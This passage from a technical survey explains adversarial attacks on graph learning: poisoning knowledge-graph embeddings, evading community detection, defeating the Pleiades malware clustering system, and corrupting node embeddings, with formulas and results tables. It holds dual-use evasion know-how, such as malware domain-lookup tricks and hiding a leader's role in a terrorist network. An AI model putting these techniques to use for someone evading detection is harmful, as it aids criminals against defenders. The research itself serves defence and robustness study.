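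Retraining the model for every candidate would be too slow, so they estimate the effect. An added fact with the same object pulls $e_o$ towards its own combined vector $z'$. If the other vectors stay the same, the target's score changes by approximately

$$\Delta\psi\approx(1-\varphi)\,z_{s,r}^\top\big(H_o+\varphi(1-\varphi)\,z'z'^\top\big)^{-1}z'$$

Here $\varphi$ is the probability that the model already gives to the added fact, and the matrix $H_o$ measures how strongly the existing facts hold $e_o$ in place. If they hold it equally in all directions, the target's score falls when $z'$ points away from $z_{s,r}$ and rises when it points the same way. An attacker can use the same formula to suppress a true fact or promote a false one. Adding a fact whose $\varphi$ is already close to 1 has almost no effect, because training on it barely changes the model.

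There are still too many false facts to check one by one. YAGO3-10, a knowledge graph with 123,170 entities and 37 relations, has about 4.5 million possible false facts for a single target. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore search for the most harmful vector $z'$ and train a second network to convert it back into a subject and a relation. This reduced the share of test questions whose correct answer ranked first, by up to 50.7% on YAGO3-10 and 27.3% on WN18, a graph of relations between words.

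Later attacks differ mainly in what the attacker may edit and see. In *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (2021), the attacker knows the model and its vectors and may make one edit among the facts that share an entity with the target. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), the attacker never sees the test facts and tries to lower performance on all of them with a fixed number of additions or deletions. *RAG Safety* (2025) examines the same risk for language models that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph before answering.

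### Defences against a changing opponent

Lin and colleagues suggest defending SEAL by adding attacked graphs to its training data, but leave this for future work. Chen and colleagues also leave defences to others, and Pu and colleagues test none. All three papers therefore report success rates against undefended predictors.

When the aim is privacy, the defender changes the graph. *Learning-based Privacy-Preserving Graph Publishing Against Sensitive Link Inference Attacks* (2025) studies a publisher who alters a graph before release so that others can't infer its sensitive links. The publisher trains this protection against a model that scores pairs of nodes by the angle between their vectors, by the product of the vectors, or with a small neural network. The protection weakened only slightly when the opponent used a different one of these three methods from the one used in training. But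 all three rely on nodes being similar, so an adaptive test would need an opponent who knows how the publisher alters graphs and trains a predictor to infer the sensitive links despite those changes.

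## How can a person or group escape community detection?

A community detection algorithm divides a network into groups whose members have many links to one another and few to outsiders. The groups can reveal things people never declared, such as their religion or politics. People who can't edit the algorithm can still change the links it uses.

Many of these algorithms look for the division with the highest modularity, the share of edges inside communities minus the share expected by chance.

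Suppose that a, b and c are all friends, as are d, e and f, and that a friendship between c and d connects the two triangles. Six of the seven edges lie inside a triangle, and each triangle has half of the 14 edge ends. If the ends paired up at random, both ends of an edge would land in a given triangle with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Splitting the graph into the two triangles therefore scores 6/7 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 0.357. To get out of the first group, a drops b and befriends d and e. The graph has eight edges after these three changes.

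| Division | Share of edges inside | Share expected by chance | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} | 0.625 | 0.508 | 0.117 |
| {b, c} and {a, d, e, f} | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The second division is now the best one possible, so an algorithm that maximises modularity moves a to the other group. With only two of the three changes, the old division would still have scored higher.

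Finding the best division is NP-hard, so practical algorithms approximate it. The popular Louvain algorithm starts with every node in its own community, moves nodes to the communities where they raise modularity most, merges each community into a single node and repeats. Some algorithms use criteria other than modularity. Infomap, for example, looks for the division that gives the shortest description of a random walk through the network.

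### Cutting links inside the group and adding links outside

DICE ("disconnect internally, connect externally"), the random baseline in several of the experiments above, began as a way to hide a whole group. With a budget of $b$ changes, the members cut $d$ links among themselves and use the other $b-d$ to add links to outsiders. Waniek and colleagues designed it for people who know neither the rest of the network nor the detection algorithm in use.

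They also proposed a score for how well a group $C$ is hidden:

$$\mu=\alpha\,\frac{s-1}{(k-1)\,g}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{o}{n-|C|}$$

Here $k$ is the number of communities the algorithm found (at least two), $s$ is the number of those that contain members of the group, and $g$ is the largest number of members in any one community. Of the $n-|C|$ outsiders, $o$ share a community with a member. The first fraction is higher when the group is more spread out, and the second is higher when its members are hidden among more outsiders. Waniek and colleagues weighted the two equally, with $\alpha=0.5$.

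In the example above, the old group {a, b, c} is now split between two communities, with at most two members in each, and all three outsiders are in a's community. The group's score is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 out of 1. That seems too high, because b and c still form a community of their own.

The experiments used seven detection algorithms on three terrorist networks, fragments of Facebook, Twitter and Google+, and random graphs. Each began with a community that the algorithm had found exactly, so its score started at 0, and allowed roughly one change per member. How well DICE hid the community depended on the algorithm, and Infomap seemed the hardest to fool. The balance between cuts and additions mattered little, which helps the members because outsiders can refuse friend requests and each cut ends a real relationship.

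A second heuristic, ROAM ("remove one, add many"), helps a leader look less important. The leader introduces their best-connected contact to several of their other contacts, then drops their own link to the best-connected one. This lowers the leader's ranking on standard measures of importance while preserving much of their influence. In the network behind the September 11 attacks, a few such changes disguised Mohamed Atta's leading position.

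The DICE score ignores how hiding affects the group itself, so members who cut every tie among themselves could get the maximum score. Fionda and Pirrò addressed this in their work on community deception. *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search* describes their Deception Score as combining spread and hiding with reachability, meaning whether the members can still reach one another. They also chose the changes more deliberately than DICE does, using one method based on modularity and another based on a quantity they call safeness. *Hide and Seek* (2021) pursues the same goal within a fixed budget and avoids an exhaustive search, which would require knowing the whole network.

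### A genetic search against every community at once

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *GA Based Q-Attack on Community Detection*, aimed more broadly to disrupt the division of the entire network, so that nobody's community would be easy to find. Each change they make is a rewiring, in which a person drops one link and gains another. The person's number of friends stays the same, which makes the change less conspicuous.

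Q-Attack searches for the best set of rewirings with a genetic algorithm:

1. Create 100 random lists of rewirings.
2. Apply each list to the graph, run the detector and compute the modularity $Q$ of the division it finds. The fitness of the list is $e^{-Q}$, so lower modularity means higher fitness.
3. Choose parents at random, with better odds for fitter lists, and swap parts of their lists to make new ones.
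4. Change a few rewirings at random, and replace the worst tenth of the new lists with the best tenth of the old.
5. Repeat for 500 generations.

This method takes about 50,000 runs of the detector, so it suits small networks. The number of rewirings was 5% of the number of links in the networks of a karate club (34 members) and a group of dolphins (62), and 2% in a network of American college football teams (115). Each rewiring is two edge flips, so these budgets are twice as large when counted in flips, as is usual.

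For comparison, Chen and colleagues tried two simple rules that replace a link inside a community with one to another community. One rule picks the people to rewire at random, and the other picks those with the most links. The table shows the average percentage fall in modularity, and in normalised mutual information with the known groups, across six detectors.

| Graph | Measure | Random people | Well-connected people | Q-Attack |
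|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | Modularity | 10.4 | 14.2 | 40.5 |
| Karate club | Agreement with known groups | 22.3 | 14.7 | 50.6 |
| Dolphins | Modularity | 6.9 | 10.5 | 25.0 |
| Dolphins | Agreement with known groups | 15.0 | 11.9 | 34.3 |
| Football | Modularity | 2.7 | 2.6 | 11.4 |
| Football | Agreement with known groups | 0.8 | 0.5 | 14.5 |

Q-Attack was far stronger than either rule, partly because it could test its changes on the detector. It also had some effect on detectors it had never queried. Rewirings planned against Louvain on the karate club network reduced the modularity found by the other five detectors by 21% on average. Those planned against label propagation, which gives each node the most common label among its neighbours, reduced it by only 7%.

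### What counts as damage without true labels

Modularity can fall because the detector missed the best division or because the altered graph no longer has a good one. In the example of the two triangles, the highest possible modularity falls from 0.357 to 0.125, so the score drops even if an algorithm finds the new best division. Q-Attack's modularity results can't distinguish between these two causes.

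Comparing the output with known groups does not entirely avoid the problem, because detectors don't fully recover such groups even on clean data. The karate club split in two after a dispute, but Louvain found four communities in it, and their normalised mutual information with the real split was only 0.59 before any attack. The football teams belong to 12 known communities, and random rewiring slightly improved the average agreement with them.

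The two measures can also rank attacks differently. On the karate club and dolphin networks, rewiring well-connected members lowered modularity more than rewiring random members did, but lowered agreement with the known groups less. Chen and colleagues suggest that well-connected members hold the structure together but are in the middle of their communities, so a detector is unlikely to assign them to the wrong one.

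A paper's topic doesn't depend on its citations, but a community often consists only of its links. If a really becomes friends with d and e, moving a to their group is correct. If the friendships are fake, the new grouping fits the graph but not a's actual relationships. Much of the research on hiding is therefore about the narrower question of whether the people who changed their links got the result they wanted.

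### Hiding chosen people from a neural detector

Newer detectors use graph neural networks, and the people they analyse usually cannot query them. A platform may run detection only in the background, for instance to place advertisements. *Adversarial Attack on Community Detection by Hiding Individuals* (2020) introduced CD-ATTACK for this situation. The attacker has a set of nodes to hide and uses a surrogate detector to plan changes to the graph.

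The surrogate is a graph neural network that divides the nodes so as to keep the normalised cut small:

$$\text{Ncut}=\sum_c\frac{\text{edges leaving }c}{k_c}$$

As before, $k_c$ is the sum of the degrees in community $c$. A low normalised cut means that few of each community's edge ends belong to links that leave it. In the two triangles, the natural split has a normalised cut of 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29. After a's three changes, this rises to 0.76, which is higher than the 0.67 for the split that moves a. The same three changes therefore work against algorithms based on either modularity or normalised cut, which helps explain why an attack on a surrogate can carry over to other detectors.

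A second network, the graph generator, learns to produce the altered graph. The limit on visible changes is part of its training, so the attacker doesn't have to filter out conspicuous graphs afterwards. On four real-world datasets, CD-ATTACK hid nodes better than every competing method, and its altered graphs also worked against other detectors based on graph learning. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) treats the problem as a game between attacker and defender and adds a defence, CD-DEFENSE, that made the detectors more robust in experiments.

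### Leaving one particular community

In *Evading Community Detection via Counterfactual Neighborhood Search*, Bernini, Silvestri and Tolomei start from a single person who wants advice of the form "if you unfollow X and Y, you will no longer appear in community Z". This advice is a counterfactual, meaning it describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. They call the task of finding such a change community membership hiding.

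Let $C$ be the person's old community and $C'$ the new one, both without the person. The attempt succeeds if

$$\frac{2\,|C\cap C'|}{|C|+|C'|}\le\tau$$

In the main experiments, $\tau$ is 0.5. If each community has 100 other members, the person counts as hidden even when 50 of those members belong to both. A stricter threshold would make more sense for someone who fears being linked to a banned party.

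Bernini and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent to hide a person from community detection by changing the person's links one at a time. The agent can only cut links to members of the person's community or add links to people outside it. It earns a reward for hiding the person and a penalty for each change that disturbs the graph or other people's communities. They trained it on one small network, Words, against a greedy modularity algorithm, then tested it on five networks.

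The table shows success rates (%) when the number of changes was half the average degree (edges divided by nodes), or about 3 in the Wikipedia network and 34 in the Facebook one. Walktrap, a detector based on random walks, was not used in training.

| Network | Nodes | Greedy, agent | Greedy, random changes | Walktrap, agent | Walktrap, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 34 | 54.0 | 31.6 | 41.7 | 30.3 |
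| Words | 112 | 71.7 | 57.0 | 64.0 | 52.7 |
| Wikipedia votes | 889 | 49.6 | 35.3 | 45.7 | 35.3 |
| US power grid | 4,941 | 71.3 | 38.0 | 56.0 | 42.7 |
| Facebook | 6,386 | 33.6 | 24.3 | 32.3 | 27.0 |

The agent beat random changes in every test, but often only modestly. On Facebook with Louvain as the detector, the agent succeeded 56.0% of the time and random changes succeeded 48.6% of the time. Much of the agent's success there probably came from how easily Louvain's communities shift, rather than from the agent's choice of changes. ROAM, which has a different purpose, had inconsistent results. It hid only 5.3% of nodes from the greedy algorithm on Facebook, but on the power grid it hid 64.0% from Walktrap, which was more than the agent hid.

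Silvestri, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025), in *Community Membership Hiding via Gradient-based Optimization*, replaced the agent with gradients. The detector is a black box with no gradient, so they built a substitute. Every other node gets a score for its importance in the network, based on measures such as its degree. The score sets a preferred value for the link to that node, close to 0 for an important node inside the community and close to 1 for an important node outside it. The attacker then minimises

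$$\lVert\tilde A_u-(A_u+\hat p)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert\hat p\rVert$$

where $A_u$ is the person's row of the adjacency matrix, $\tilde A_u$ contains the preferred values and $\hat p$ the changes. The second term keeps the changes small. Whenever the rounded values alter a real link, the method reruns the detector and stops if the person is hidden. If it exceeds the budget, it starts again from a new random point.

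On the Wikipedia network, with the same budget as above, the success rates (%) were:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Gradient method | Learning agent | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 77.6 | 46.6 | 44.8 |
| 0.5 | 79.8 | 58.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.8 | 99.6 | 88.8 | 91.0 |

The gradient method was clearly better at the stricter thresholds. At 0.8, random changes also hid 91% of people, so success at that threshold is weak evidence that a method works. The gradient method was 1.2 to 5.3 times as fast as the agent, and on Facebook it took 24 seconds per person, compared with the agent's 128. Some of its advantage may come from repeated checks against the detector. When it was tested against a different detector from the one it had queried, it no longer beat all the alternatives on larger networks. Silvestri and colleagues suspect that it overfits to the detector it queries.

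A person can also easily meet this definition by cutting every link, which leaves a community of one that has no overlap with the old community. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that total isolation technically counts, though their experiments never produced it. *Evading Overlapping Community Detection via Proxy Node Injection* (2025) argues that trivial strategies can solve the problem whenever each person belongs to exactly one community. It therefore studies overlapping communities, where a person may have several memberships and hiding one of them remains difficult.

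*Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) requires that a community be hidden without changing any node's degree. *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies how to hide a community from detectors that use graph neural networks.

Both membership-hiding methods assume full knowledge of the graph and the ability to run the detector, so the platform itself could most easily offer this kind of advice. An ordinary user would have to collect their contacts' friend lists and guess whether the changes had worked, perhaps by checking whether targeted advertisements stopped. Bernini and colleagues also warn that several people hiding at once could undo one another's changes if their neighbourhoods overlap.

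### A malware detector under attack

*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on Pleiades, a malware detection system already in commercial use. Some malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them until one reaches its operators. Most of the names don't exist, so infected computers make failed lookups for the same names. Pleiades connects each computer to the non-existent names it looked up and clusters names that the same computers request. A classifier then uses the spelling of the names in a cluster to identify the malware family.

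The researchers rebuilt Pleiades and ran it on 12 days of traffic from a US telecommunications company. An average day had 262,000 computers and 1.8 million non-existent names. They considered three attackers:

| Attacker's knowledge | Data available |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Their own infected computers and public information |
| Moderate | Also the traffic of a university network with 8,782 computers |
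| Perfect | Also the company's full graph |

All three attackers also know the algorithms and their settings and have a good copy of the classifier, so even the weakest knows the system well, though not the data.

The first attack adds noise by making each infected computer look up a harmless-looking name for every malicious one. The two sets of names have identical links, so no clustering method can separate them using the graph, and each cluster becomes at least half noise. Pleiades mislabelled one of 267 malware clusters before the attack and all of them afterwards, even when the attacker had minimal knowledge. Replacing the original spectral clustering, which keeps only the strongest patterns in the graph, didn't help. The share of correctly labelled clusters fell from 80% to 2% with Louvain and from 89% to 0.8% with node2vec.

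Extra lookups could make an infected computer stand out, but 91% of infected computers already looked up more non-existent domain names than 95% of computers on the network, and the extra lookups barely changed their rank. The other 9% rose on average from the 70th percentile to the 89th, so a simple alarm set at the 95th percentile would have missed many of them.

In the second attack, the attacker reduces the number of domain names the malware uses, or the number of infected computers that look up each one, until the names fall into a huge cluster of leftovers. The researchers tested this on 10 computers that were infected with the Suppobox malware and looked up 618 names between them. Under spectral clustering, 75% of all possible combinations of the two numbers worked, so an attacker with minimal knowledge could choose at random and probably succeed. An attacker with the full graph could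 keep 380 names and let all 10 computers look up every one. This attacker would give up some names but have more links than the malware had before.

The attacker with university data could test the attack on that data first. Every combination that worked on the university network also worked on the company's much larger one, because small groups are harder to detect in a large graph. Louvain resisted this second attack because evading it would have required giving each infected computer its own list of names, which would make the malware very hard to control.

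Chen and colleagues tried two defences. Keeping 200 patterns in the spectral clustering instead of 35 cut the success rate of the second attack from about 75% to 25%. The attacker would then have to give up 79% of the links between computers and names to be sure of hiding. They defended against the first attack by retraining the classifier on noisy clusters. With Louvain and node2vec, the retrained classifier labelled 98% of the attacked clusters correctly, but false alarms also rose, from 0.32% to 1.64% for one malware family.

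The retrained classifier was tested on the same type of noise it had trained on, in some tests at twice the amount. The researchers accept that an attacker who invented a new style of harmless-looking name would evade it for a while. They had also found real attempts at evasion in the company's traffic, all of which failed.

### What a certificate can promise

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the first certificate for community detection. It covers two kinds of attack on a chosen set of nodes. A splitting attack separates nodes that belong together, as a person does when leaving a group. A merging attack puts nodes from different communities into the same one.

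Like the certificates for node classification, the method takes a vote over random copies of the graph. In each copy, every pair of nodes that the attacker might edit switches between linked and unlinked with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays the same. The detector divides each copy into communities, and the vote is on whether the chosen nodes are all in one community.

Suppose the winning answer has at least a share $p$ of the votes, and the attacker changes one edge. The altered version of that edge appears in 30% of the copies of the clean graph and 70% of the copies of the attacked graph. In the worst case, every losing vote comes from copies with the altered version, so the losing share grows by a factor of 7/3. The answer is safe if

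$$\tfrac{7}{3}(1-p)<\tfrac12$$

which requires $p$ to be above 79%. A similar calculation for two changes requires 90%. Jia and colleagues used 10,000 copies and a confidence level of 99.9%, so even a unanimous vote shows only that $p$ is at least 99.93%. That is enough for 14 changes and no more. They also proved that no method using this noise can guarantee more without assumptions about the detector.

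The tests used Louvain on an email network of 1,005 people at a research institution, and on networks of computer scientists and Amazon products with more than 300,000 nodes each. The attacker could change only the links among 100 randomly chosen nodes, which could represent fake or hijacked accounts, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes to other links. With less noise, the detector was more accurate on the clean graph, but its certified accuracy fell faster as the attacker changed more links. For larger sets of nodes, it was harder to certify that they all belonged to the same community and easier to certify that they didn't.

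The certificate covers only one question about one set of nodes. Jia and colleagues don't resolve how to turn such votes into a complete division of the network, and they expect the result might be less accurate than ordinary detection. They also argue that a guarantee shouldn't cover too many changes, because enough changes alter the true communities.

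## How is a network embedding attacked when no task has been fixed?

Operators often compute one vector for each node and reuse the vectors for several tasks, some of which they may not have planned yet. An attacker who corrupts the vectors can harm all of these tasks at once. But most of the attacks described so far maximise the error on a known task, and here the task is unknown, so the attacker has no such error to maximise.

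### From random walks to a matrix

The most common target is *DeepWalk*, which Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014) adapted from a method that learns the meanings of words from text. The program starts many walks at every node, each moving to a random neighbour at every step. It treats the walks as sentences and the nodes as words. It gives each node a vector and adjusts the vectors until each one predicts the nodes that appear within a few steps of its own node in the walks. Nodes with similar neighbourhoods therefore get similar vectors. Training uses no labels, so the same vectors can serve many tasks.

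Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, proved that with very long walks this procedure is equivalent to factorising a matrix, which means finding short vectors whose products reproduce its entries. The matrix contains the logarithms of

$$M_{uv}=\frac{\text{vol}}{b\,T}\cdot\frac{1}{d_v}\sum_{r=1}^{T}(P^r)_{uv}$$

Here $P=D^{-1}A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, so $(P^r)_{uv}$ is the probability that a random walk from $u$ is at $v$ after $r$ steps. The window $T$ is the largest number of steps that counts as "near", $d_v$ is the degree of $v$, and vol is the sum of all degrees. For each pair of nodes from the walks, training also uses $b$ random pairs as counterexamples (negative sampling).

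With $b=1$, $M_{uv}$ is the number of times $u$ and $v$ appear near each other, divided by the number expected by chance. In the five-person network from the first section, with a window of 2, $M_{uv}$ is 1.67 for Ana and Ben and 0.42 for Ana and Dev. If Ben befriends Eli, the value for Ana and Ben falls to 1.33, although their friendship hasn't changed.

The proof assumes a connected, undirected, non-bipartite graph. It also assumes negative sampling, whereas Perozzi and colleagues used a different method to speed up training. The attacks below therefore rely on a close variant of the original method.

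### No labels and no gradient

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, measured the quality of an embedding by DeepWalk's own training loss, which needs no labels. The attacker looks for the altered graph $\hat A$ on which even the best vectors $Z^*$ have a high loss:

$$\max_{\hat A}\ \mathcal L(\hat A,Z^*)\quad\text{where}\quad Z^*=\arg\min_Z\mathcal L(\hat A,Z)$$

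An attacker can't differentiate through DeepWalk's training, as Metattack did for a similar poisoning problem, because DeepWalk trains on randomly sampled walks and the sampling step has no gradient. Each edge flip also changes which walks are possible, so an attacker who tested flips directly would have to resample walks and retrain for every candidate.

### Estimating the damage from the spectrum

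The matrix form avoids both the walks and the training. With $K$-dimensional vectors, DeepWalk can at best keep the $K$ strongest patterns in its matrix and must lose the rest. The singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure how strong these patterns are, so the lowest possible loss is

$$\mathcal L=\Big(\sum_{p=K+1}^{n}\sigma_p^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

Raising this value makes the graph harder to summarise in $K$ dimensions. Recomputing the singular values for every candidate flip would be too slow, so Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate the change with first-order perturbation theory.

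A plain adjacency matrix illustrates the idea. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If $u$ is an eigenvector of length 1, adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes its eigenvalue by about $2u_iu_j$, and deleting one changes it by about $-2u_iu_j$. The leading eigenvalue of a triangle is 2, and the three entries of its eigenvector are all $1/\sqrt3$. Deleting an edge gives an estimated eigenvalue of $2-\frac23\approx1.333$, while the true value is $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. The estimate is rough because the deletion removes a third of the graph's edges. In a test with 5,000 random flips on Cora-ML, the errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues.

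DeepWalk's matrix also depends on the degrees, which change with every flip. Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore use the eigenvalues that solve $Au=\lambda Du$, for which the estimate becomes

$$\lambda'\approx\lambda+w\big(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big)$$

with $w=1$ for an addition and $w=-1$ for a deletion. The estimated eigenvalues give an upper limit on each singular value of the matrix before the logarithm:

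$$\tilde\sigma=\frac{1}{d_{\min}}\left|\sum_{r=1}^{T}(\lambda')^r\right|$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree in the altered graph. The whole attack has four steps:

1. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the clean graph once.
2. List the candidate flips. For deletions, these are all the edges except one per node, kept so that no node ends up isolated. For additions, they are 20,000 random pairs of unjoined nodes.
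3. Estimate the eigenvalues after each flip and use them to estimate the loss.
4. Rank the candidates and make the flips with the highest estimated loss, up to the budget.

This ranking ignores the logarithm because no known method predicts its effect on the singular values. It also scores each flip separately, although periodically recomputing the exact eigenvalues did not help. On Cora-ML, with 32-dimensional vectors, the estimated loss had a 0.90 correlation with the true loss over 20,000 candidate flips, compared with only 0.11 for a gradient-based estimate.

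### What the spectral attack achieved

After each attack, Bojchevski and Günnemann retrained DeepWalk and tested how useful the new vectors were to a simple classifier. In the network of political blogs, adding about 1,000 links (6% of the total) reduced classification performance by more than 23%. Deleting links did less harm there. The most effective way to add links was to start with several times too many, chosen at random, and then use the ranking to decide which of them to remove.

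Deletions did moderate damage on the citation graphs. Removing 500 edges (6.3%) from Cora-ML lowered the classification score by 5.2% when DeepWalk factorised the matrix directly and by 4.7% when it used sampled walks, so the matrix approximates the sampled-walk procedure well. The same deletions lowered the score by 3.5% for node2vec and by 2.3% for a graph convolutional network. A baseline that removes the most central edges lowered none of the four scores by more than 1.3%. The attack still worked when half the nodes were off limits. The chosen edges had no distinctive degrees or centrality, so a simple filter on those properties could not find them.

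The targeted version of the attack fixes a task. To get a node misclassified, the attacker trains a classifier on the clean vectors, which requires labels, then estimates how each flip at that node would move its vector and picks the flips that most reduce the classification margin. The budget was the node's degree plus three, and every node in Cora-ML served as a target. On average, the attack caused 77.9% of nodes to be misclassified, compared with 33.6% for random flips. Gosch and colleagues' objection about changed classes applies to this budget too.

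In a targeted attack on link prediction, flipping about 12.5% of Cora-ML's edges reduced average precision by almost 10%. Deleting edges did more harm than adding them, the reverse of the result on the political blogs.

### Attacks that choose a task first

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, used the same matrix but took link prediction as the task from the start. They let edges have fractional weights and follow the gradient from a link's score back to the adjacency matrix. The difficult step is to find how a node's vector $X_i$ moves when an entry $Z_{ij}$ of the factorised matrix changes. If the context vectors $Y_j$, which represent nodes in their role as neighbours, stay fixed, the answer is

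$$\frac{\partial X_i}{\partial Z_{ij}}=\Big(\sum_{j'}Y_{j'}Y_{j'}^\top\Big)^{-1}Y_j$$

where the sum runs over the entries in row $i$ that the method fits. Missing edges start with a weight of 0.001, since at zero they would have no gradient. At the end, the attacker adds the missing edges whose weights rose closest to 1, or deletes the existing edges whose weights fell closest to 0.

The table shows average precision before and after 300 changes, about 6% of the links in Cora. Qiu and colleagues proved that LINE, an embedding method, amounts to DeepWalk with a window of 1.

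| Graph | Method | No attack | Random additions | Chosen additions | Chosen deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.503 | 0.835 |
| Cora | LINE | 0.909 | 0.905 | 0.766 | 0.861 |
| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.433 | 0.832 |
| Citeseer | LINE | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.570 | 0.880 |

The test had equal numbers of real and false links, so guessing would score about 0.5. The attacker's chosen additions therefore made DeepWalk no better than guessing on both graphs. However, the attacker planned the changes using the same pairs that later formed the test, which most attackers would not know.

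Adding edges did much more harm than deleting them here, while Bojchevski and Günnemann found the opposite for link prediction. The two attacks search for edges in different ways, so we can't tell from these results whether embeddings are inherently more sensitive to added or deleted edges.

One case study used a co-authorship network of 1,000 researchers, half in machine learning and data mining and half in computer security. Only 3.6% of the co-authorships crossed between the two fields, but 39 of the first 40 links that the attack added did. When the goal was to raise the score of one pair, the attack mostly connected each person to the other's neighbours. A simple rule that connects both people to the most important nodes around them did about as well as using the gradient.

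Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, design an attack on one model and transfer it to others. They train a graph convolutional network with labels, repeatedly add or remove the edge between the pair of nodes with the largest gradient of the target's loss, and give the altered graph to other embedding methods. On Cora, with up to 20 changes per target, a classifier using DeepWalk vectors then misclassified 97% of targets. DICE, which uses no gradients, reached 94% with only about one more change per target. The gradient attack succeeded on 100% of targets against the graph convolutional network itself, and DICE on 55%. DeepWalk was probably easier to attack without gradients because it uses only the edges, while the convolutional network also uses the words in each paper. On the denser network of political blogs, the gap for DeepWalk was wider, with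 82% for the gradient attack and 65% for DICE.

### Treating embedding methods as filters

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019), in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, assume an attacker who sees the graph and its features but no labels, predictions or model parameters. Their method, GF-Attack, treats each embedding method as a filter that smooths signals over the graph:

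$$X'=\sigma\big(h(S)\,X\,\Theta\big)$$

$S$ is a matrix built from the edges, $h$ is a polynomial, $\Theta$ contains the learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each entry. In a graph convolutional network with $K$ layers, $h(S)$ is approximately $(\hat A+I)^K$, where $\hat A$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $I$ the identity matrix. DeepWalk fits the same form if each node's only feature is its own identity. The attacker knows $h(S)$ and $X$ but not $\Theta$, so they attack the filter by maximising

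$$\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\lambda_i'^{\,2}\cdot\sum_{i=T+1}^{n}\lVert u_i^\top X\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda'_i$ and $u_i$ are the filter's eigenvalues and eigenvectors after a flip, in descending order. $T$ is now the number of patterns kept, as $K$ was for DeepWalk. This is an upper limit on the part of the filtered signal that a $T$-dimensional summary loses, so the idea is close to that of the spectral attack. The attacker estimates the eigenvalues in the same way, scores every possible flip at the target node and makes the best one. The published algorithm re-estimates only the eigenvalues. If it keeps the old eigenvectors, the second factor barely differs between flips, and the features have little influence on the choice.

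The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the attacker could flip one edge per target.

| Graph | Model | Accuracy before (%) | Random flip | RL-S2V | Bojchevski and Günnemann | GF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 80.2 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Cora | DeepWalk | 77.2 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 72.5 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
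| Citeseer | DeepWalk | 69.7 | 6.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Pubmed | GCN | 80.4 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Pubmed | DeepWalk | 78.7 | 1.3 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |

GF-Attack was the strongest attack against graph convolutional networks. Against DeepWalk, it was slightly weaker than the attack designed for DeepWalk on two of the three graphs. It took 13 seconds per node on Citeseer, compared with 147 for the DeepWalk attack and 223 for RL-S2V. Chang and colleagues kept the parameters learned on the clean graph, so these are evasion results. A later version, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021), extends the tests to five models and proves that the attack needs no assumption about the number of layers or the window size.

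### Attacking contrastive learning

Many newer embedding methods use contrastive learning. The program makes two altered copies of the graph, for instance by dropping random edges and hiding some features, and a graph neural network computes a vector for every node in each copy. Training pulls a node's two vectors, $z_i$ and $z_i'$, together and pushes the vectors of different nodes apart. The loss for node $i$ is

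$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(z_i,z_i')/\tau}}{e^{s(z_i,z_i')/\tau}+\sum_{j\ne i}\big(e^{s(z_i,z_j)/\tau}+e^{s(z_i,z_j')/\tau}\big)}$$

where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Since training already tolerates random changes to the graph, such methods might be expected to resist deliberate ones.

*Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses this loss as the attacker's objective. Its method, CLGA, trains the model, computes the gradient of the loss for every possible edge in both copies, and adds the two gradients. An edge that is missing from one copy by chance gets a large gradient in each copy, but with opposite signs. Adding the gradients mostly cancels them, so the attacker doesn't mistake random noise for an important edge. After averaging over several pairs of copies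 to reduce the noise further, the attacker flips one edge and retrains the model. Changing 10% of Cora's edges this way takes more than 500 training runs.

The table shows the accuracy (%) of a classifier that used the vectors after the attacker changed 1% or 10% of the edges. Of the four attacks, only DICE and Metattack use labels.

| Attack | Cora, 1% | Cora, 10% | Citeseer, 1% | Citeseer, 10% | PolBlogs, 1% | PolBlogs, 10% |
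|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLGA | 73.2 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 53.7 | 80.9 | 77.3 |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | 74.9 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| DICE | 77.1 | 72.4 | 62.6 | 52.5 | 81.1 | 73.9 |
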